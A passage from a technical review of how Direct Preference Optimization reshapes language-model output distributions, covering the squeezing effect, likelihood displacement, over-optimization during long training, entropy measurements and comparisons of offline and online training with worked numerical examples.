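The derivative of $\log p_k$ is $1-p_k$ with respect to the response's own logit and $-p_j$ with respect to any other logit. To push response $k$ down with step size $\eta$, gradient descent subtracts $\eta$ times these derivatives:

$$z_k\leftarrow z_k-\eta(1-p_k),\qquad z_j\leftarrow z_j+\eta p_j\quad(j\neq k).$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to that response's current probability, so the favorite rises most.

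Suppose four responses have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and training pushes down the last one with step size 1. The logits change by +0.60, +0.25, +0.10 and −0.95. The second and third responses become less likely even though their logits rise, because the first response's logit rises more. The table shows the result of pushing down each response in turn.

| Response pushed down | New probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
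|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.03 |
| First | 0.45, 0.36, 0.12, 0.06 | 1.15 |
| Second | 0.80, 0.09, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.73, 0.21, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Fourth | 0.71, 0.21, 0.07, 0.01 | 0.81 |

Only pushing down the favorite makes the distribution broader.

For a small step, the change in the log-probability of any other response $i$ is

$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\Big(p_i+p_k-\sum_j p_j^2\Big).$$

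The sum of squares is the chance that two samples from the model are the same, which is 0.435 here. When training pushes down the rejected response, another response gains probability only if the two responses' combined probability exceeds this sum. If the fourth response is rejected, the first gains because their combined probability is 0.65, but the second loses because the combined probability is only 0.30. If the first response is rejected, all the others gain because its probability of 0.60 already exceeds 0.435. Squeezing is therefore worst when the distribution is already peaked, which makes the sum of squares large, and when the rejected response is rare, which makes $p_k$ small.

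A rare rejected response has little probability to lose, so much of the favorite's gain must come from other responses. In the example, pushing down the fourth response raises the first by about 11 percentage points, and 65% of that gain comes from the second and third. When the second is pushed down instead, only 16% of the first's gain comes from the third and fourth. Squeezing is strongest in this sense when the rejected response is rare, but entropy doesn't always fall most in that case. Pushing down the second response reduces entropy more in the example because it directly removes the main alternative.

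The effect on entropy also has a simple form for small steps:

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=p_k\,(H+\log p_k)-\mathrm{Cov}_p(p,\log p).$$

The covariance is never negative, because $p$ and $\log p$ rise together, so the second term can only reduce entropy. The first term is positive only if the rejected response has a probability above $e^{-H}$, or 36% in the example. Lowering the probability of a rarer response therefore always reduces entropy. If the response is so rare that $p_k$ is practically zero, the first term vanishes, and the step mainly sharpens the rest of the distribution.

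Offline datasets contain many rejected responses that the model would almost never write, since much of the text came from people or other models. The DPO loss weights each pair by $\beta\sigma(-m)$, which depends on the margin $m$ and not on how likely the rejected response is. Every margin is zero at the start of training, so a rejected response that the model would write once in a million attempts gets the same weight as one it writes often. The weight shrinks as the margin grows, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, argues that it often doesn't shrink enough when the rejected response is easy to tell apart from the chosen one. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* extends the analysis to GRPO, where the training responses change at every step.

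### What the chosen response changes

The four-response example leaves out the half of the DPO gradient that raises the chosen response, which also lowers every other logit in proportion to its response's probability. If both responses are in the same softmax and each logit can move freely, this exactly cancels the opposite effect from pushing the rejected response down. A step of size $\eta$ then raises the chosen logit by $\eta$, lowers the rejected one by $\eta$, and leaves the rest unchanged. If the third response is chosen and the fourth is rejected, a step of size 1 gives probabilities of 0.53, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.02. The most likely response loses probability, and the entropy rises to 1.08 nats.

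The squeezing effect depends on the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses acting after different preceding text. A language model computes a separate softmax for each new token, given the text before it. Suppose the chosen response begins "You could" and the rejected one "You should". At the first word the gradients cancel completely, and at the second they raise the probability of "could" and lower that of "should". From the third word on, the preceding texts differ, so DPO raises the probability of the chosen tokens after "You could" and lowers that of the rejected tokens after "You should", where no upward gradient offsets the squeezing effect.

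This would hardly matter if the squeeze stayed there, because the model is learning not to write "You should". But a neural network's weights affect all its predictions, so whether squeezing reduces the diversity of a model's answers depends on how far the effect spreads to texts the model still writes. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but leave the interaction between the two gradients to later research. Their proof covers only the push, so evidence that squeezing happens under DPO has to come from trained models.

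### Measurements in language models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions, and random sentences. All of these eventually became less likely during DPO.

To find where the probability went, the researchers recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each chosen response, whether or not the response used that token. The sum of the log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, or passes through the data. During ordinary fine-tuning, the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves rose only from about −130 to −90. DPO had concentrated far more probability on the most likely next token, as the squeezing effect predicts. Because this increase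 appeared in the contexts of chosen responses, squeezing had spread beyond the rejected text.

This is good evidence that next-token predictions became narrower, but weaker evidence that answers became less varied. The predictions were measured on text from the dataset, which the model has become less likely to write. They could be less certain when the model generates its own answers.

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the measurements with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH (the HH-RLHF dataset). Relative to the fine-tuned model, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected responses by 26.35, while that of the most likely output rose by 5.85. In a chosen response of 100 tokens, each token would become about 11% less likely on average. The log-probability of unrelated responses fell about as much as that of the rejected ones, by 24.76 in one part of the paper and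 27.55 in another.

The gap between chosen and rejected responses grew by 14.45, close to the change of 13.9 that the ideal optimum requires for an 80:20 vote at β = 0.1. The loss of probability for unrelated responses isn't necessarily a loss of useful variety, since an assistant should rarely answer a different question. The increase in the probability of the most likely output is better evidence of squeezing than either of these changes.

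Displacement also varies between models. With the same dataset, the chosen responses lost 6.24 under Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 under LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, they became more likely under LLaMA-7B. LLaMA-7B may simply have learned less, since on Anthropic-HH it lowered the rejected responses by only 0.88 and so had barely begun to separate the pairs.

### What happens when the push is weaker

If squeezing comes from pushing down rare responses, making them less rare before DPO should help. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and rejected responses, then ran DPO. The most likely tokens gained less probability, and the other responses lost it more slowly. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than one with ordinary fine-tuning, winning about 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. But when Mouiche and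 Bahi tried the same method on Pythia-410M, the chosen responses fell by 12.20, slightly more than under ordinary DPO.

Mouiche and Bahi's own method weakens the push directly. For each rejected response, they calculate the geometric mean $s$ of its token probabilities and multiply the response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate,

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big).$$

A rejected response with an average token probability of 0.20 keeps 99% of its influence, one at 0.10 keeps half, and one near zero keeps less than 1%. The table compares this method with DPO and IPO on Pythia-410M by the change in log-probability relative to the fine-tuned model.

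| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Gated DPO | +1.17 | −7.31 | 8.48 | −1.42 |

With the gate, the chosen responses gained probability in all eight combinations of model and dataset tested. A comparison with IPO suggests that much of this benefit comes from leaving a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses, since IPO reaches the same gap as gated DPO and avoids most of the displacement without a gate. At that gap, gated DPO still protects the chosen and unrelated responses better than IPO does, and this extra protection is the part of the benefit most likely to come from a reduced squeeze.

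The gate also shrinks the rejected response's contribution to the margin, which keeps the weight $\sigma(-m)$ from fading, so training keeps pushing up the chosen response's probability for longer. A rise in that probability therefore can't be attributed entirely to less squeezing. Judge models preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the comparisons used only 30 prompts. Mouiche and Bahi discuss entropy only for a small simulation and did not measure the diversity of the language models' answers.

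*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) changes the optimizer and keeps the loss the same. Sharpness-aware minimization takes a small trial step that increases the loss, measures the gradient there, then applies that gradient to the original weights. In the four-response example, a trial step half the size of the real one temporarily flattens the distribution to 0.53, 0.26, 0.11 and 0.10. The gradient measured there raises the favorite's logit by 0.53 instead of 0.60. After the real step, the favorite has 69% of the probability instead of 71%, and the entropy is 0.84 nats instead of 0.81.

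Their theory describes this in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes in a given direction. In their simplified model, a push-down step multiplies the model's error along a direction of curvature $\lambda$ by about $1+a\lambda$, where $a$ is the effective step size, so errors grow fastest where the curvature is highest. A suitable trial step of size $b$ changes the factor to $1+a(\lambda-b\lambda^2)$, which slows growth most in those same directions.

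Luo and colleagues apply the trial step only to the model's last layer, which adds 2–3% to the training time. In tests with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the chosen responses gained probability, the rejected ones lost it more slowly, and the probability of the most likely output stopped growing. With Pythia-2.8B, the win rate against the fine-tuned model rose from 70.5% to 72.3% on Anthropic-HH and from 84.2% to 89.6% on Reddit summaries. When the trial step was too large, the results were worse than with ordinary DPO.

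They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT. On the training prompts, ordinary DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 77.0%, while DPO with the trial step raised it to 81.4%. The drop under ordinary DPO is much smaller than the one Razin and colleagues found with the same model, so the severity of displacement seems to depend on training details. Like Mouiche and Bahi, they did not measure diversity.

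The push that these interventions treat as harmful may also help the model generalize. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) examines the two parts of the DPO gradient separately. On data like the training set, the pull mostly determines the final result, and the push has no clear effect on it. On other data, the push begins to affect the model's behavior later in training. The paper suggests that this may give DPO an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, though the effect on win rates was ambiguous.

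### Is displacement just a measure of distance?

A fall in the chosen response's probability can also have a more innocent explanation. For any trained model $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so samples from the reference model must become less likely on average as soon as the model changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO, which makes its samples resemble those responses. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the likelihood of chosen responses should fall during DPO.

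The average fall in log-probability for responses sampled from the reference model measures how far training moved the model, not whether its outputs became more or less diverse. In the cat-name example from the beginning, names sampled from the reference model lose 1.09 nats of log-probability on average when the model collapses onto Luna. They would still lose 0.11 nats on average if training instead made all four names equally likely, although entropy would reach its maximum.

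Two experiments support this reading. When Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarize Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell if the model had first been fine-tuned as usual. Without that fine-tuning, the log-probabilities of chosen responses stayed above their starting level. In a later study of direct alignment algorithms, Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates at first rose as chosen responses became less likely, and declined only after the likelihood had fallen further, so some displacement accompanies useful learning.

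But the identity applies to samples from the reference model, and chosen responses only approximate these. If they were exact samples, no method could raise their average log-probability. Gated DPO raised it, and so did ordinary DPO on the lowest-scoring pairs in Razin and colleagues' experiment. They also found displacement in models that had not gone through fine-tuning. Distance from the reference model may account for part of a large fall, but it can't explain why similar pairs cause more displacement than dissimilar ones.

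The identity also does not show which responses become more likely. *From r to Q* notes that the probability moves to responses outside the data and warns of overfitting. This can happen because the DPO loss does not penalize such a shift, as the analysis of its minimizers showed.

### When displacement reduces diversity

The effect of displacement on entropy depends on which responses gain probability and how likely they already were. In the earlier example with four responses, the first is now the chosen response and the second is the rejected one. All three outcomes in the table lower the probability of both and make the chosen response five times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss.

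| Where the probability goes | Chosen | Rejected | Other two | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05 | 1.03 |
| Both other responses | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.30, 0.22 | 1.26 |
| A new favorite | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.60, 0.10 | 1.03 |
| Almost entirely one response | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.86, 0.02 | 0.52 |

In the third row, the probabilities only swap places, so the entropy doesn't change. Replacing refusals with compliance could fit either this row or the second. If the chosen and rejected responses are both uncommon and the probability they lose goes to whatever was already most likely, entropy must fall. Squeezing produces this outcome, and Ren and Sutherland's measurements suggest that it is common for individual tokens under offline DPO.

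Displacement can also change entropy without affecting semantic diversity, because rewordings count as different outputs in the entropy calculation. For example, moving probability from "Yes" to the same word with a leading space does not change the meaning.

Squeezing alone doesn't easily explain the Olmo 3 results. If DPO had mainly made the model more confident about each next token, its 16 answers to a prompt should have shared more of their wording. But during DPO, the Instruct model's lexical diversity rose on most tasks while its semantic diversity fell. Longer answers or a change of style could hide some squeezing, and the Olmo 3 study did not track the probabilities of chosen responses or of the model's most likely tokens. To connect squeezing to the loss of semantic diversity, an experiment would have to record these probabilities during DPO, sample answers from the same checkpoints,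 and test whether a gate or a trial step preserves semantic diversity at an equal KL divergence from the reference model.

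## What happens when DPO is trained too long?

Long training is another way to distinguish between the explanations. A model converging on a finite target should slow down as it approaches and then stay there, while a model following a loss with no finite minimum should keep moving. In experiments, DPO models usually keep moving, and their answers get worse after an early peak. It is less clear whether the answers also become less varied, because most of these experiments measured quality and not diversity.

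### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment for their 2024 study of direct alignment algorithms. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, then trained them on 92,000 preference pairs with DPO, IPO or SLiC, using seven values of β. At several points during a single epoch, the models summarized 256 new posts, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset.

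Win rates first rose with KL divergence and then fell. When β was small, most runs did best after a quarter of the epoch and then got worse as the KL divergence kept growing. At the batch size used, a quarter of an epoch is about 180 updates, so the best checkpoint came only about 30 updates after the learning rate reached its full value. Gemma 2 2B showed a similar rise and fall when trained on Anthropic-HH.

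Later experiments put the peak at very different points:

- Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trained Llama-3.2-3B with β = 0.01, and most methods peaked after 30–40% of the data.
- Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere's Command R models and saw some DPO and IPO runs decline after 1,000 steps, about half an epoch.
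- Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found that win rates rose for the first few epochs before dropping, with every base model they tried.

The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to when a model is overtrained, and so is the loss. Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between a checkpoint's loss and its win rate, and Barla and colleagues missed the best checkpoint when they stopped DPO at the lowest evaluation loss.

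The 1B Pythia model moved furthest from its reference model and declined almost immediately, while the 6.9B model held up better. In DPO, one network is both the policy and the implicit reward model, so a smaller policy also means a weaker reward model. This helps explain an apparent conflict with *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which varied the two separately in ordinary RLHF. With the reward model held fixed, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, while larger reward models gave better results.

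The choice of loss also mattered. At the same β, IPO kept the KL divergence lower than DPO did, and the 6.9B model showed little or no decline under IPO. This fits the difference between the losses, because IPO has a finite best margin and DPO has none when every pair has a fixed winner. But the 1B model also declined under IPO, and SLiC, whose gradient vanishes once the margin reaches 1, behaved much like DPO. An unbounded margin is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the decline. The SLiC result is weak evidence at small β, though, because at β = 0.01 a margin of 1 requires a change of 100 nats in the log-ratio, and many pairs may not get that far in one epoch.

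Gao and colleagues had described the rise and fall under reinforcement learning with a simple curve. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$ and fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the gain in true reward over the starting model is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The gain peaks at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$. It falls back to zero at $e\,d^*$, so a model has lost all its improvement once its KL divergence is about 7.4 times the value at the peak. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the true reward with GPT-4 win rates and found that the curve also fits DPO, IPO and SLiC, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the data support a curve that rises and then falls but don't single out this formula.

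### Does continued drift rule out a finite target?

A model that is still changing after one epoch may not have reached its target, the ideal optimum. For an 80:20 vote, reaching that optimum requires changing the log-ratio by 13.9 nats at β = 0.1 and by 139 nats at β = 0.01. The runs with small β drifted most, but they also needed the largest change. Growing KL divergence is evidence against the target explanation only if the model has already passed the target. Rafailov and colleagues did not check this by comparing margins with vote shares.

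Falling quality is not proof of a missed target either. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which only selects among the starting model's responses. It changes no weights, so it has neither harmful gradients nor a feedback loop, and the true reward still rose and then fell. Selecting hard for an imperfect reward is enough to produce the hump. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reach a related conclusion about the limits of the data. In their model, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ grows roughly as

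$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

Ten times as many comparisons would then extend the useful KL budget by only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. The tests of this law used best-of-n and direct reweighting of the starting model, not DPO. A DPO model approaching the exact optimum of a badly estimated reward should also get worse, so over-optimization alone is compatible with the target explanation.

A decline in the first quarter of an epoch on human labels probably has a cause other than fixed winners. During the first epoch, the model sees each pair only once, so every label is a fresh draw from the raters' votes, and the average gradient moves the model toward the finite margin that matches those votes. The pull toward infinite margins becomes serious when the model returns to the same labels in later epochs, or when raters agree almost unanimously.

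A likely explanation is that the loss does not constrain responses outside the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues isolate this problem in a toy experiment with nine routes through a tree. The network first learned three routes from demonstrations, then trained on a single pair made up of two of them. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, probability moved to routes outside the pair. It concentrated on a few of those routes instead of spreading evenly, which is a small-scale collapse without any on-policy sampling.

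*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds because individual runs varied a lot. DPO and IPO again moved probability to outside routes, but a method called KTO did not. KTO scores the chosen and rejected responses separately against a baseline, so lowering both by the same amount changes its loss but not that of DPO or IPO. The comparison suggests that the loss allows the drift, while the optimizer and the network determine where the probability goes. However, the seven outside routes include the third demonstration, so some of the gain may have gone to a route the network had already learned.

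The same weakness appears in the mathematics of larger models. Let $h(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ and $u=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$. Nguyen and colleagues expand the loss around the start of training, where $u=0$. For DPO this gives

$$-\log\sigma(\beta u)\approx\log 2-\frac{\beta u}{2}+\frac{\beta^2u^2}{8}.$$

The linear term widens the margin and the squared term holds it back. If the current model has just written both responses, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the loss contains a real penalty for drift. If both responses come from the reference model, then

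$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[u^2]=\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[h(y)\right].$$

Variance does not change when every value falls by the same amount. Offline DPO therefore penalizes uneven changes among the responses in the data, but not a uniform drop that shifts probability to responses outside the data.

Nguyen and colleagues point to a part of the offline gradient that lowers the probability of both responses, and does so more strongly the further the model has drifted. But when both responses have fallen equally, the rest of the gradient exactly cancels that push, so the squared term doesn't cause this kind of drift, though it doesn't prevent it either.

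Rafailov and colleagues suggest why a small β makes matters worse. One can read a DPO model's logits as estimates of how much reward each next token will lead to. The value of an unfinished text is then

$$V=\beta\log\sum_t\pi_{\text{ref}}(t)\,e^{q(t)/\beta},$$

where $q(t)$ is the reward for token $t$ plus the value of the text that follows it. At a large β, $V$ is close to the average of $q$, and at a small β it is close to the maximum. Suppose the model wrongly gives a value of 1 to a token that never appears in the data, the reference model gives that token 1%, and all other tokens have value 0. Then $V$ is 0.02 at β = 1, 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.95 at β = 0.01. A single error about an unseen token can dominate the estimate and spread to everything before it. This would be a kind of feedback from the model's own mistakes that needs no sampling, but it is an interpretation of DPO and not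 an experimental result.

### What happens to entropy during a run?

Shi and colleagues come closest to measuring diversity throughout training. They trained Command R models with 7 and 35 billion parameters for one epoch. Every 50 steps, they calculated the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens as a stand-in for how varied the answers to one prompt would be. They also counted distinct words and phrases across answers to 433 prompts, and used a reward model to compare these answers with those of other assistants.

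Overtraining can make a model's predictions too narrow or too flat, depending on the loss. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy rose and then fell, often starting to fall at about the same time as the win rate. The number of distinct phrases kept rising, so an overtrained model could become more certain about each next token while its vocabulary across prompts became more varied. With a hinge loss related to SLiC, the entropy continued to rise, but the ten most likely tokens lost probability to the rest of the vocabulary, and the output became more random.

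The late fall in entropy under DPO fits the squeezing effect, but squeezing alone doesn't explain the early rise, since pushing down rare responses should reduce entropy from the start. A narrow target could explain both phases. Suppose the reference model gives two responses probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the target puts almost all the probability on the less likely one because raters prefer it. As the model moves toward the target, entropy rises from 0.50 nats to 0.69, when the responses are equally likely, and then falls almost to zero. The turning point doesn't show which explanation is right, and next-token entropy doesn't show whether complete answers to the same prompt became more alike in meaning.

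Shi and colleagues propose stopping training when the entropy drops below a threshold. Entropy is a more useful signal than the loss because it often changes when quality does. Under the hinge loss, however, monitoring entropy would not detect the decline in quality, so they recommend also watching the total probability of the top ten tokens.

### Can changing the method stop the drift?

Nguyen and colleagues try to restore the missing KL penalty without generating new text. They multiply each pair's loss by

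$$w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

with a cap on large values. If the reference model wrote the data and can produce everything the current model can, this makes the old pairs count as often as they would in fresh samples. A pair loses influence as its responses become unlikely. If both become half as likely, it keeps a quarter of its weight, and after falls as large as those Mouiche and Bahi measured under ordinary DPO, it would keep about $2\times10^{-17}$.

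At β = 0.01, the model trained with the weighted method stopped drifting at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and avoided the decline in quality over two epochs. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to early stopping, because fewer and fewer pairs affect the model as training goes on. Gao and colleagues had found a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where the KL penalty made the true reward level off sooner but did not improve it at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

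The weighted method is also a test of the on-policy explanation, because it restores the weighting by the model's own probabilities that in theory drives the feedback loop, but keeps the dataset fixed. The weighting reduced drift, but the experiments compared quality and KL divergence, so they don't show whether it made the answers more or less alike.

Gorbatovski and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach and update the reference model during training. In TR-DPO, their "trust region" version of DPO, they either blend the current weights into the reference model at every step or replace it with the current model at fixed intervals, from 16 to 1,024 steps in their tests. They argue that the loss flattens as the margin grows, which makes it hard for the model to recover once the chosen responses start losing probability. Replacing the reference model resets every margin to zero and restores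 the full gradient.

Each replacement also changes the target. If training reached the exact optimum before every replacement, the policy after $k$ stages would be

$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

which is the original target with β divided by $k$. On Anthropic-HH, replacing the reference model every 512 steps gives three stages in an epoch, so the effective β could be as low as a third of the nominal one. If quality declined simply because the target was too sharp, TR-DPO should have made the decline worse.

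TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training, usually improved quality over DPO. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of general instructions, rose from 18.2% under DPO to 27.7% under TR-DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues compared Pythia models at equal KL divergence from the original reference model, both chosen and rejected responses kept more of their probability under TR-DPO. The best update interval depended on the setup. For Llama-3-8B, the 27.7% came from replacing the reference model every 32 steps, the best of the intervals they tried. But with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH, replacing it every 64 steps made TR-DPO worse than DPO, losing 51% of comparisons and winning only 30%.

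The TR-DPO paper also measured Self-BLEU, which scores how much wording a model's outputs share. At the same Self-BLEU, the trust-region methods produced better answers, so they had a better trade-off between quality and variety of wording. This doesn't mean that TR-DPO gives more varied answers than DPO at the same β, and the comparison didn't test semantic diversity.

Barla and colleagues use disagreement between models to detect where the data are too thin. Their method, PEPO, trains several models on separate parts of the dataset and bases each response's probability on the lowest that any model assigns. With enough models, the win rate rose and then stayed level instead of dropping.

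This remedy could reduce diversity even as it protects quality. Suppose one model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another gives them 50%, 1% and 49%. Taking the lower probability for each answer and rescaling gives 96%, 2% and 2%, ignoring a correction factor in the full method. This caution is useful if the two disputed answers were bad, but if they were good answers that happened to appear in only one part of the data, PEPO has made valid alternatives rare.

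### Why equal KL does not mean equal collapse

Many of these comparisons treat KL divergence as the amount of optimization a model has undergone. Gao and colleagues found that this works well within one method but warn against using it to compare different ones. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of at most

$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

so choosing the best of 1,000 responses costs only about 5.9 nats. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence, both to improve the true reward and to over-optimize it. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward at all, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially.

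KL divergence is no better as a measure of lost diversity. If a reference model gives one response 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, swapping those probabilities produces a KL divergence of 0.83 nats but leaves the entropy unchanged. Removing the less likely response produces only 0.22 nats, although the model now gives the same answer every time. Judged by KL divergence alone, a model that has kept its diversity can therefore look more collapsed than one that has lost it.

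## Does training on fresh samples make collapse better or worse?

Training on fresh samples should make collapse worse if the on-policy explanation is right, but may reduce it if the optimizer explanation is right. Each prediction holds in some settings, but no experiment has yet compared the diversity of complete answers after offline and online DPO under equal conditions.

### How the feedback loop works

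In each round of on-policy training, the model writes a batch of responses, and likely responses appear more often than rare ones. The update then makes the good responses in the batch more likely, so a common good response gains more than a rare one. A good response that doesn't appear in the batch loses probability as the others gain it. The next batch comes from this slightly narrower model.

Part of this loop works even without chance. In Sinha and colleagues' equation for plain reward maximization, Luna (40%) pulls ahead of Milo (30%) when both have reward 1 and the other two cat names have reward 0. The equation also determines how far. If $z$ stands for a name's logit, the equation implies that

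$$e^{-z_{\text{Milo}}}-e^{-z_{\text{Luna}}}$$

never changes. Training raises both logits, so both terms shrink by the same amount, and the ratio between them has to grow. By the time Oliver and Biscuit have only 1% left between them, Luna has 80% and Milo 19%. Luna began 1.3 times as likely as Milo and is now 4.3 times as likely, although the two names are equally good.

The loop needs some worse responses to continue, although Sinha and colleagues describe this collapse as inevitable even when rewards are equal. If all four names had reward 1, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would not change. With a KL penalty, exact training eventually restores the original ratio between Luna and Milo.

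Chance also contributes separately to collapse. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* isolates this effect by giving every response a reward of 1, so the reward favors none of them. The average update is then zero, but each update still depends on which responses the model happened to write. Suppose a model gives two answers 50% each, and each round moves the split by ten percentage points in a random direction. The average probability of each answer stays at 50%, but the entropy falls from 0.69 nats to 0.67 after one round and to an average of 0.65 after two, because an uneven split has less entropy than an even one.

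The paper proves that expected entropy falls in this way if entropy is a concave function of the model's weights along every possible update. With two responses and freely adjustable logits, this condition fails once the probability of the more likely response passes about 82%. Small random updates then raise expected entropy slightly, so the theorem explains the start of a collapse better than the end.

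In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on school math problems, entropy drifted down, as the theorem predicts. The researchers also tried giving every response a reward of −1, which usually raises entropy because it pushes down likely responses more often than rare ones. The theorem still predicts that entropy falls on average, so the occasional decreases must be large enough to outweigh the more frequent increases. The experiments did show large decreases.

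### The same loss with fresher samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, came closest to comparing training with and without fresh samples. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss and varied $s$, the number of training steps between updates to the copy of the model that writes the training responses. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the responses. In fully online DPO, $s=1$, so the current model writes every batch. They also trained models with GRPO, always on current samples.

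The offline responses came from the starting version of the same model rather than from people or another model. The comparison therefore tests the effect of the samples' age without also changing their source.

The researchers trained separate models for math and open-ended requests. For math, a program checked each final answer, and each training pair combined a random correct response with a random incorrect one. The open-ended prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model scored the responses to them, and each pair combined the best with the worst. The table shows accuracy on two sets of math problems and scores on two automated tests of general instruction following, with GPT-4o as the judge.

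| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Fresh samples clearly improved quality, but training didn't require new ones at every step. On math, refreshing them every 100 steps worked as well. On open-ended requests, refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use, but refreshing every 10 steps came close to fully online training on AlpacaEval.

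Lanchantin and colleagues also tracked the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions. On math, it fell substantially under GRPO and under every version of DPO except the offline one, as the on-policy explanation predicts. However, they measured entropy on the responses used for training, and in the offline run the current model had not written those responses. They point out that offline DPO may therefore have reduced entropy too, without this measurement showing it.

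Ren and Sutherland also measured next-token predictions on training text and found that offline DPO made the model much more confident, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues found a flat offline curve. This may be because their rejected responses came from the starting model and were therefore fairly likely, which should weaken the squeezing effect. Their offline model may also have changed less.

Better accuracy can lower entropy too, because a model usually has more ways of being wrong than of being right. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective* separates the two effects. If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability $\rho$, its entropy is

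$$H=h(\rho)+\rho H_{\text{correct}}+(1-\rho)H_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of being right or wrong, at most 0.69 nats, and the other two terms use the entropy among correct and among wrong answers. In the paper's experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If they had three times as much, the rise from 34% to 39% on NuminaMath would reduce total entropy by only about 4%, even with correct answers as varied as before. Accuracy may have risen more on the training problems, but it probably doesn't account for most of a substantial fall.

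### What the moving reference model changes

The math comparison has a more serious problem because the runs differ in their targets as well as their samples. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the model that generates the responses in the semi-online and online runs, but kept it fixed in the offline run.

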